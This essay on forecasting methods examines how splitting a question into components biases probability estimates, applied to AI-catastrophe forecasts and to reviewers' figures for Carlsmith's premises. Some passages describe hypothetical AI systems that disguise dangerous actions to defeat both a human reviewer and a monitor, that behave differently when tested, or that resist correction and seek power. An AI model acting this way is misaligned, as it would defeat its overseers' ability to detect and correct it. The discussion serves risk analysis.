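It also matters whether people give one number for the whole list or one for each item. Fox and Clemen asked which business school would top the next *Business Week* ranking. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports that people gave "a school other than Wharton" no higher probability when the question listed the alternatives as Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another school. The total for those schools rose only when people judged each one separately. Everyone in the study presumably knew that Harvard had a business school, so a reminder could not have explained the rise.

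### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen explained the result by partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that a typical person starts by giving every category on the list an equal share, then adjusts for what they know about the categories, but not by enough. They call the equal shares an "ignorance prior". In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), Clemen and Ulu likewise model a judgement as a weighted mix of a person's support for an event and a prior belief. In its simplest form, with n categories and a weight w between 0 and 1, the mix is

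judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × own belief

If the event covers several of the categories, say k of them, the equal share is k/n.

Fox and Clemen surveyed members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study and practise the assessment of probabilities, and their results provide real numbers for the formula. They asked how many members the society would have in five years and gave each of two groups five ranges. Only one range was above 1,000 members in the first group's list, compared with four in the second's. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

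If both groups had the same underlying belief, b, and the same weight, then

12% = w × 20% + (1 − w) × b

27% = w × 80% + (1 − w) × b

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 15% = w × 60%, so w is one quarter and b is about 9%. This estimate is rough because it treats two groups' medians as if they came from one person, but it suggests that even specialists in probability gave about a quarter of the weight to the form's layout.

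Suppose a forecaster believes AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and gives the same 25% weight to equal shares across the form's categories. If the form offers "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the forecaster will answer 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, or 20%. If the form splits catastrophe into misuse, loss of control and war, three of the four categories are catastrophes, and the total rises to about 26%. If the form keeps catastrophe as one category and splits "no catastrophe" into three, the answer falls to about 14%.

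Partition dependence may also explain why the "other" categories in Jeff Kaufman's first cryonics model were given too much probability. People tend to assign too little probability to a single catch-all category, but when there are several, they can assign a share to each.

### Wording, knowledge and money

A question can suggest categories without listing any. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked students at the University of Chicago for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will be hotter or that it won't, and the median answer was 30%. Other students were asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. That wording brings seven days to mind, and the median answer was 15%, close to one in seven.

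In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans, after publishing their analysis plan. The table shows the participants' median answers.

| Event | Yes/no wording | Wording that suggests a list | Equal share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
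| IBM rises most among 30 large companies' shares | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| One applicant among 100 gets one of ten jobs | 70% | 50% | 10% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction, although the difference for IBM was small enough to be due to chance. The weekday question is a useful control because equal shares for the seven days give a figure above one half. The list wording raised the answer to that question, so such wording does not simply make people more cautious. The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003, when samples ranged from 42 to 144 people.

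Ding and Feldman did not replicate one of the original findings. In 2003, 23% of students preferred a bet on a company's shares to a certain $10 when the bet had the yes/no wording, against 11% with the list wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference in the opposite direction and well within chance. But the earlier students knew that some of them would receive what they chose, while the later participants got a fixed payment. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the overall result as mixed, while Ding and Feldman call it mostly successful.

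Many people also ignored the suggested categories. Of those who got the yes/no wording about Sunday, 19% answered within five percentage points of one half, but 34% answered within five points of one in seven, apparently having thought of the seven days on their own.

People who know the subject are less affected by how a question is split. Fox and Clemen asked business students where two share indexes would stand at the end of the year. The median student claimed no knowledge of the Jakarta index. The median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 25% when that range was one category of four and 75% when it was three of four, exactly matching equal shares. For the American NASDAQ index, where the median knowledge rating was 7 out of 10, the figures were 25% and 50%. By the formula, the weight on equal shares was 1 for the Jakarta index and one half for the NASDAQ.

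Direct experience of the frequencies also reduces the bias. In *Between Ignorance and Truth*, See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) showed people shapes flashing on a screen, in four forms and two colours. Afterwards, people's estimates of how often they had seen each form leaned towards one quarter, and their estimates for each colour leaned towards one half. The bias shrank when the shapes appeared more slowly and more often, but did not disappear.

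Financial incentives don't remove the effect either. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues studied prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 0.35 can serve as a probability of 35%. They divided each event's possible results into four ranges, then merged two of the ranges for one group of traders and the other two for another group. A summary of the study by The Journalist's Resource gives the prices for the temperature in Münster, Germany. Separate contracts for 20 to 23.9 degrees and for 24 degrees or more traded at 0.354 and 0.496, a total of 0.85, while a single contract for anything above 20 degrees traded at 0.707.

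Across the laboratory markets, which had 192 participants, splitting a range in two raised its total price by an average of 0.267 for financial events, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather. If traders had priced every range equally, the increase would have been about 0.33. The effect also appeared among 456 people who bet on basketball and football results over several weeks, rather than in a short laboratory session.

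Sonnemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 153 markets on economic statistics and in horse-race betting. The traders in the economic markets worked at major financial institutions, and Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes them as intelligent and well informed. Their prices predicted the statistics adequately but still leaned towards equal probabilities. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because nobody randomly assigned the traders to different categories. Some other feature of the markets could explain the pattern, though Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no single alternative fits all four sets of data.

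### Why routes and steps bias the total in opposite directions

Forecasters must estimate a conditional probability at each step of a conjunctive breakdown, and people seem to judge those by counting categories as well. Fox and Levav found in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people typically divide the possibilities into events they treat as interchangeable, cross out those the new information rules out, and count the rest. Grouping the events differently changed people's answers. A step such as "given that dangerous systems exist, will someone deploy them?" has two obvious possibilities, so a forecaster who counts will start near one half.

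Suppose an outcome needs six steps, the forecaster's real belief about each is 90%, and the weight on equal shares is again one quarter. The forecaster will write 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 90%, or 80%, for each step. Multiplying the six written estimates gives 26%, while the forecaster's real beliefs imply 53%.

If a forecaster really believes that each of six independent routes has a 2% chance of producing the outcome, the same pull towards one half turns each 2% into 14%. The probability that at least one route succeeds then comes to 60% instead of 11%. Putting the routes in one list, with "none of these" as a seventh category, would reduce the error. If the routes are mutually exclusive, so that the forecaster's real beliefs add up to 12%, the formula gives a total of about 30% for the six routes in that list.

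So listing more routes to an outcome tends to raise its estimated probability, and listing more required steps tends to lower it, which is the mechanism behind the multiple stage fallacy. But when a forecaster thinks a required step has only a 20% chance, the pull towards one half raises the estimate for that step, and the product comes out too high. In a long list, this matters mostly for outcomes that are very unlikely anyway.

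People who judge the whole outcome directly make the opposite errors. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of bets on coloured marbles. The first bet paid if a marble drawn from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. The second paid if seven draws in a row from a 90% red bag were all red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%. They also preferred the first bet to one that paid if at least one of seven draws from a 10% red bag was red, which has a 52% chance.

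Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explain this by anchoring, the tendency to start from a salient number and move too little from it. Here that number is the probability of a single draw, 90% in one case and 10% in the other. They expected the same error to make people too optimistic about plans in which many things must go right, such as launching a new product. They also expected it to make people underestimate the risk from complex systems, such as nuclear reactors, in which the failure of any one essential part can cause an accident.

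This is a good reason to decompose a forecast, since anyone who multiplies 0.9 by itself seven times will not overrate that bet. But Bar-Hillel's participants knew the exact probability of each draw, so multiplying could only help. When forecasters have to guess the probability of each step, decomposing replaces the error of judging the whole by intuition with the errors in those guesses, and experiments have to show which is larger.

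### When decomposed estimates are more accurate

Most of those experiments concern quantities, because researchers can look up the right answers. For example, to estimate how much paint a country's households buy in a year, a person could guess directly or could multiply estimates of the number of households, the share that paint in a given year and the amount each of those uses. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to answer problems in one form or the other. Those who answered the decomposed version were more accurate, especially on problems people knew little about.

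MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, examined when decomposition improves estimates. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that it had improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, meaning very large numbers that people had little idea of, but not on six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made the other estimates worse.

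Splitting a quantity into components improves an estimate only when the components' combined error is smaller than the error of a direct guess. Suppose people's direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of ten, but they can instead multiply three components that they typically get wrong by a factor of two. If the component errors are independent, some will cancel. Errors in a product add on a logarithmic scale, so the combined error is typically √3 × log 2, or a factor of about 3.3 rather than ten. But if the direct guesses were wrong only by a factor of two, the same split would make the estimate worse. And if all three component errors point the same way, as they might when one mistaken assumption affects them all, the product is wrong by a factor of eight.

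In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions (how likely each possible value is) instead of single best guesses. Decomposing the quantities improved neither the accuracy of the distributions nor their calibration (how well people's stated confidence matched how often they were right). Overconfidence about the components may be part of the reason. If people give too narrow a range for each component, the combined range will usually be too narrow as well, even when a computer combines them correctly.

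A forecaster can expect decomposition to help when the components are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors are mostly independent. Adding components does not help by itself.

### Tests on language models

Language models make it possible to run such tests on many real forecasts at once. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, having separate agents forecast a handful of subquestions improved the average Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The gain is modest, and it may not come entirely from splitting the question, because the additional agents also do more research.

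Just telling a model how to reason seems to help less. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on several models, and most made a negligible difference. Telling a model to consider how often similar events had happened helped slightly, but telling it to use Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities step by step as evidence comes in) made its forecasts clearly worse. The models tested were much weaker than those available in late 2026, which may handle the same instructions better.

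In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether models' answers to related questions were consistent. For instance, they asked for the probability of A, of B given A, and of both A and B, which by the chain rule should equal the product of the first two. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could make by betting against the answers. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores, so inconsistency can be a sign of inaccurate forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

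### From cars and share prices to AI

The direction of these biases probably carries over to forecasts of AI risk better than their size does. Partition dependence appeared among students, specialists in decision analysis and professional traders, and there is no obvious reason AI forecasters would be immune. But the weight people gave to equal shares ranged from about a quarter to 1 in Fox and Clemen's studies alone, and no experiment described here measured it for forecasts decades ahead.

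AI researchers know far more about their subject than the students knew about the Jakarta index, which should help them, but the kind of knowledge also matters. The students who judged the NASDAQ index could remember its past levels, and the people who watched shapes on a screen could see each kind many times. Nobody has watched a series of AI catastrophes and near misses, so experts on how AI systems work may still have little evidence for judging how likely an AI system is to take power.

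Several components of Murray and colleagues' cyberattack model have past records, while the total effect of AI is hard to guess directly. MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting a question improved accuracy under similar conditions. But Carlsmith's premise about how hard it is to build safe systems is not obviously easier to estimate than the chance of catastrophe itself, so the experiments on accuracy give little reason to expect that splitting the question made his answer more accurate.

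The language-model tests come closer to real forecasting, but most of their questions resolve within months. Paleka and colleagues have also released questions that will resolve in 2028, which will extend the record by a few years. Omitted causes will be harder to study. Fischhoff and colleagues could calculate how much belonged under "all other problems" because they had removed the branches themselves, but nobody has a complete tree for AI.

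## How a decomposition decides what counts as new and which precedents apply

People in the partition dependence experiments gave different numbers even though they had the same knowledge. When forecasters split a question about AI risk, their choice of components can also change which knowledge they use, because they look for past cases that match the wording of each component.

### From components to precedents

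Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a drone carrying blood is to arrive on time. A forecaster first names the components: the weather has to allow the flight, the drone has to work, and somebody has to collect the delivery. The forecaster then judges which of these are new. The hospital has dealt with weather and deliveries for years, but it has never used a drone. For the two familiar components, the forecaster uses rates from past records. Bad weather grounds small aircraft on 5% of days, and staff miss 1% of deliveries. For the drone, the forecaster guesses a failure rate of 4%. Multiplying the three success rates, 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, gives about a 90% chance that the blood arrives on time.

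The judgement about what is new determines which numbers come from evidence and which from guesswork, and it depends on the wording. For example, "this model of drone works" has no record, but the same machine also fits the description "a small battery-powered aircraft works", which may have a record of a hundred thousand flights. If only 0.5% of those flights failed, using that record raises the forecast to 94%.

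Political events can also look new or familiar depending on how they are described. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A Greek exit from the eurozone in 2015 would have been the first by any country, but it would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. Each of these descriptions would have been accurate. A forecaster still has to decide which past cases resemble the new one in ways that affect the outcome, and can easily pick cases just because they fit the wording.

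### One outcome split in two ways

The following example and its numbers are invented. Two forecasters want to know how likely people are to lose control of AI. The first breaks the question into stages in the life of a technology, from adoption to correction, while the second breaks it into features of the AI system itself.

| By the technology's life | Probability | By the system itself | Probability |
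|---|---|---|---|
| AI is widely used | 0.9 | It outplans humans | 0.8 |
| It has a serious failure | 0.5 | Its aims conflict with ours | 0.4 |
| Institutions fail to correct it | 0.05 | Nothing stops it | 0.5 |
| Product | about 2% | Product | 16% |

The first forecaster can find precedents for every component. Most useful inventions spread, and about half of the widespread ones in this forecaster's records had a serious failure at some point. Institutions such as regulators and courts eventually corrected nineteen of twenty such failures, so 5% went uncorrected. The second forecaster knows of no machine that has outplanned people in general, so all three numbers are guesses, and putting the last at 50% is close to admitting ignorance.

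The second total is about seven times the first because of the last component. The first two components multiply to 45% in the first list and only 32% in the second, so on their own they would make the second total smaller. If the second forecaster took the 5% from the record of corrected technologies, the total would be 1.6%. If the first forecaster ignored that record and wrote 50%, the total would be about 23%.

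If both lists are complete, at least one total is wrong. To reach 16%, the first forecaster would have to put the chance that institutions fail at 36% instead of 5%. To reach 2%, the second would have to put the chance that nothing stops the system at 7% instead of 50%. Both corrections depend on whether nineteen successes with things like cars and medicines are evidence about a system that can outplan the people trying to correct it, and neither list has a component for that question.

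A forecaster who already sees AI as one more technology will probably write the first list, and may then mistake the low total for a lesson from history. One who already sees AI as a new kind of agent will probably write the second list and never consult the history of institutions correcting many dangerous technologies, which is relevant evidence. In both cases, the forecaster ends up treating an initial view as a finding.

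### Broad components can cover a new mechanism

"Institutions fail to correct it" covers both a faulty car part and an AI system that resists correction. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters a great deal, because an AI system seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or avoid the clean-up. He considers an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory a better precedent than a failed bridge or a crashed plane, because the damage can grow and become harder to contain. Even a virus is an imperfect comparison, because it has no intelligence.

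Testing raises the same problem. A forecaster who includes the step "tests reveal the fault before release" can draw on a long record of testing planes and rockets, but an AI system, unlike a plane or rocket, might behave differently during a test in order to pass. Carlsmith suggests computer security as the closest parallel to AI, because people in that field have to anticipate an adversary.

He also retells a case from simulated evolution, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so some slipped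 through. The case is a precedent for tests failing against something that selection has shaped to pass them, though the organisms had no plans or intentions and one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. A forecaster thinking only of planes would not have looked for this case.

A broad component can raise a forecast too. If the component is "a more intelligent species displaces a less intelligent one", its precedents include all the large animals that died out soon after people arrived. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems. That control is also a new mechanism, with no example in the record of animal extinctions.

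### Narrow components can leave nothing to count

Adding detail to a component removes past cases from its reference class. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. Raising the threshold to 10% of the population lowers the rate to 0.2% per year, or about one event in the whole period. Some of that drop is informative, because worse catastrophes are rarer. But all the events in the count were epidemics, wars or famines, so if the forecaster also requires that a computer system caused the deaths, no cases remain at either threshold.

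An empty record gives the forecaster a great deal of freedom. A sceptic can treat it as a sign that the event is very unlikely, and a worried forecaster can set history aside and guess. Statisticians do have ways of estimating the rate of something that has never happened, but the answer depends on how many opportunities it has had. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied one such method to past inventions that had seemed threatening, none of which caused human extinction. The method starts from a standard prior, meaning a belief about the rate before seeing any cases. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next invention causes one is

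0.5 / (n + 1)

Freitas-Groff estimated the risk at 6.33% by sorting the inventions into seven broad categories, and at 0.61% by counting eighty inventions separately. Both estimates used the same history and the same number of extinctions.

Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems become possible by 2070, has a similar difficulty. The forecasts he cites for it mostly concern other milestones, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports discussions of a model based on his argument. Participants felt that people understand APS systems less well than AGI and forecast them less reliably, and that forecasting models made for AGI could not easily be adapted to APS systems. Many sceptics might accept that AGI is coming but doubt that anyone will build systems that meet Carlsmith's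 definition. His narrower term describes the danger more exactly, but there is less evidence about when such systems will exist.

Several participants also wanted to split Carlsmith's third premise in two. It combines a technical question, how hard safe systems are to build, with a question of judgement, whether dangerous ones will look attractive to deploy. People use different precedents for each. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares compares the hope that making AI safe will be easy to a programmer's hope that the code will have no bugs. On deployment, Carlsmith expects long delays between developing a system and using it widely, as happened with electricity and self-driving cars. He also notes that drug companies gain from being first to market but generally don't race to abandon safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. A forecaster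 who keeps the premise whole has to weigh both kinds of precedent in a single estimate.

### Novelty in the links between components

Sometimes the components are all familiar but depend on each other in a new way. Suppose an AI company has two safeguards against dangerous actions by its systems, a human reviewer and an automated monitor. According to past records, each misses 10% of such actions. The table shows two possible outcomes for 100 dangerous actions.

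| Outcome | Independent failures | One cause can defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards fail | 1 | 8 |
| Only the reviewer fails | 9 | 2 |
| Only the monitor fails | 9 | 2 |
| Neither fails | 81 | 88 |

The reviewer and the monitor each fail 10% of the time in both columns. In the first column, their failures are independent, so the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In the second, an AI system has learned to make some dangerous actions look routine, and these usually get past both safeguards. The monitor misses 80% of the actions that the reviewer misses, so the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. A forecaster who checks each safeguard's record separately would not notice this difference, because the individual failure rates are the same in both columns.

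As with the traveller changing planes, the error comes from using an overall rate, here the monitor's, where the chain rule requires a conditional one. A forecaster could avoid it by checking records of how often both safeguards failed together. But if those records come from a time when no AI system could disguise its actions, they will show a rate of about 1%, and the forecaster will still misjudge how the failures are linked.

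The difference grows with the number of safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together about once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

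To judge which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which they might fail. One condition is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which could exceed the level at which several techniques work. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives a reason to doubt that the techniques fail independently but doesn't provide a figure to replace that assumption.

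Steinhardt notes that the worst epidemics struck populations already weakened by famine, so multiplying the rate of famines by the rate of epidemics would understate how often the two occurred together. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise some models of cybersecurity risk for treating their components as independent or only weakly correlated. They describe an alternative, the Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which components affect which others. Experts still have to supply numbers for these effects, and Jackson and colleagues say that getting well-calibrated numbers from experts is difficult.

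Carlsmith, replying to Soares, suggests turning any factor that links several premises into a premise of its own. In the example, the forecaster would first estimate how often an action is disguised well enough to defeat both safeguards. If the estimate is 8%, and each safeguard independently misses about 2% of the remaining actions, the chance that both fail is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 × 0.02, which is again about 8%. This works only if the forecaster has already thought of disguise as a possible cause of both failures.

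### Which precedents show how society responds to warnings

Even when forecasters agree on a component, they can disagree about its precedents. Carlsmith and Soares both think the risk depends partly on what people do after a warning shot, a failure of AI that alarms the world without destroying it. Soares expects people to waste the opportunity. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that governments would not ban gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) or maintain the means to develop and deploy vaccines quickly. In his view, only a handful of academics support that research, and its benefits are doubtful. AI has visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it, so he expects restricting it to be even harder.

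Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as counterexamples. They did far less damage than the pandemic, yet his report says that such accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. He adds that people have refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

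Carlsmith's report also discusses climate change, a precedent that supports Soares's side. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem remains unsolved. Carlsmith calls the comparison sobering, though he notes that the harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace.

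With so few cases, the failure rate depends heavily on which ones a forecaster includes. Suppose the forecaster counts nuclear power and cloning as cases where society restrained a dangerous technology, and climate change as a failure. The failure rate is then one in three. Adding gain-of-function research as another failure makes it two in four, and then removing nuclear power makes it two in three. It can also be unclear whether a case is a success or a failure. The retreat from nuclear power is a success if the component is "people react strongly to accidents", but Carlsmith thinks it plausibly did more harm than good, so it might be a failure if the component is "people react wisely".

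Part of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares is about whether the world would get a large warning before an AI system could kill everyone, rather than about precedents. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before an extreme effort stops it. He thinks this would lead to international coordination and bans on research. Soares agrees that such an event might change people's minds but doubts it will happen, because he thinks an AI system powerful enough to do that much damage would probably be powerful enough to kill everyone.

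This suggests splitting the component into whether a large warning comes and whether people respond adequately if it does. Suppose two forecasters agree from history that people respond adequately to such warnings half the time, and both assume that people won't respond adequately without one. If one forecaster puts the chance of a warning at 80% and the other at 10%, they will put the chance of an adequate response at 40% and 5% respectively. More research on Chernobyl or the pandemic would not bring their forecasts closer together, because they already agree about what history shows.

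### Whether the parts can have precedents when the whole has none

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. They grant that it differs from other events only in degree, since no event has a single correct class. Estimates of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents an insurer counts, which is good enough to set prices. Suitable past cases are harder to find for a Greek exit from the eurozone, and much harder still for AI extinction. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they consider the main uncertainties.

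Theory can sometimes take the place of past cases, but they think no theory of technological progress and governance is reliable enough to do so. They object to using probabilities for unique events to justify policies that limit people's freedom, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly, because governments owe the public an explanation that reasonable people can accept. They don't object in principle to giving such probabilities.

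Freitas-Groff tried to find reference classes anyway. The table gives some of the weighted averages for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What was counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| New species far more intelligent than others | Share of other species driven to extinction | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
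| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the reference classes are combined and interpreted. Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", since each side can keep answering with another class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that readers can at least see which comparison a high or low estimate needs. Here, a high estimate relies heavily on what humans did to other species. That is useful to know, but a range this wide mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the choice of class comes down to the analyst's intuition.

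The strongest reply is that an event with no reference class can still have components that do. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large study to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system by splitting it into smaller, observable events. The analysts gave each event a probability and combined them, so they did not need a record of catastrophic accidents. For the same reason, Murray and colleagues start their estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks from attacks made without AI.

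Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this reasoning for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Scientists separately estimate how large an impact would have to be to threaten humanity, partly by using data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones, such as scores on ability tests or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on these. Some components of an AI forecast are such milestones, so Narayanan and Kapoor's position is consistent with part of the reply.

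Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites James Acton's view that forecasting the use of nuclear weapons now, with one past wartime use and several close calls, is about as hard as forecasting the 2024 American election using only the results from before 1804. Acton still thinks narrower questions are worth asking, such as how the danger would change if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. Hickman argues that much of the value for policymakers lies in identifying such precursors. This is a good argument for asking about components, although it doesn't show that the answers will be accurate.

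The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor depends on localized novelty, the claim that what is new about AI sits in some components only, so that precedents still hold for the others. To see what this assumes, let N be a new component, such as AI systems that can outplan people, and let F be a familiar one, such as institutions failing to correct a dangerous technology. The chance of both is

P(N and F) = P(N) × P(F given N)

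Every past case of F comes from a world without N, so the forecaster can estimate only P(F given not N) from the record and has to assume that P(F given N) is about the same.

If the assumption holds, precedents are very useful even to someone who knows nothing about N. If institutions fail 5% of the time with or without N, the chance that N happens and institutions fail can't exceed 5%, however likely N is. But if N raises the failure rate to 50%, that limit rises to 50% too. Past cases can't show which failure rate is right, because none of them involved N.

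Localized novelty also requires the links among the familiar components to stay the same, because one new cause could defeat several old safeguards at once. The list must include any new route to the outcome that N creates. The forecaster still needs a way to estimate N, since precedents for the other components give at most an upper limit on the outcome's probability.

For asteroids, physics supports these assumptions. Large impacts follow the same laws as small ones, and an asteroid doesn't adapt to attempts to deflect it. Methods like those of the Reactor Safety Study also assume that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits AI systems poorly, especially language models, which work in open-ended settings, reach decisions in ways that are hard to inspect, and can fail in ways that conceal their errors. Wisakanto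 and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, likewise contrast AI's novel behaviour with the failure records and well-understood systems that such methods usually rely on. In their method, assessors place each risk in a band and write down their assumptions, instead of calculating an exact probability from past failures.

A forecaster can look to weaker AI systems for partial evidence of whether the familiar rates of correction have started to change. Carlsmith warns that this could mislead, because more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect and stop. He expects fewer visible failures as systems become more capable, whether or not they have become safer. A drop in recorded incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the old rates still hold.

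## How much AI forecasters differ because of the decomposition, and how much because of the numbers

Forecasters who disagree about AI risk usually choose different components and also give them different probabilities. Holding one choice fixed makes it easier to see how much the other matters. The reviews of Carlsmith's report show the effect of the probabilities but not of the decomposition, because most of the dozen or so reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same six premises.

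### One list, many reviewers

The table gives percentages for Carlsmith and eight of the reviewers. The first six columns are his premises in order, and "Harder" is the one about how hard safe systems are to build. The last two columns give the product of those six figures and the total each person stated.

| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Harder | Damage | Power lost | Catastrophe | Product | Stated |
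|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
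| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |

Soares, who answered the three-premise version, gave the highest total, over 77%. That is nearly four million times the total from David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that AI systems would tend to seek power or that people would lose it permanently. Most of the difference between Thorstad and Carlsmith comes from two premises. Thorstad's probability that safe systems will be difficult to build is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his probability that people will lose power is 80 times lower. The other four premises together account for only a factor of seven.

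Smaller differences can also compound. Eli Lifland and Ben Garfinkel differ by no more than a factor of five on any premise, but Lifland's figure is higher on all six, so his total is 74 times Garfinkel's.

Most reviewers' stated totals match the product of their six probabilities, probably because they got the totals by multiplying. Daniel Kokotajlo is the exception, with a product of 44% and a stated total of 65%. He was worried about the multiple stage fallacy, so he may have corrected for it, or he may have counted routes outside the list. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is 87%, and it would have to be 93% to give a total of 65%. Lifland's product and stated total are both 30%, but he puts the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40%, so the routes he thinks Carlsmith leaves out add five to ten percentage points.

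The table may understate how much people's numbers differ, because the reviewers had read Carlsmith's estimates before giving their own. Leopold Aschenbrenner's figures for the second, third and fourth premises match Carlsmith's. The reviewers may also have understood the premises differently. One anonymous reviewer gave the last premise a probability far below 0.1%, while everyone else who answered gave it at least 50%. That reviewer may have misread the premise.

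### Why the premises rise and fall together

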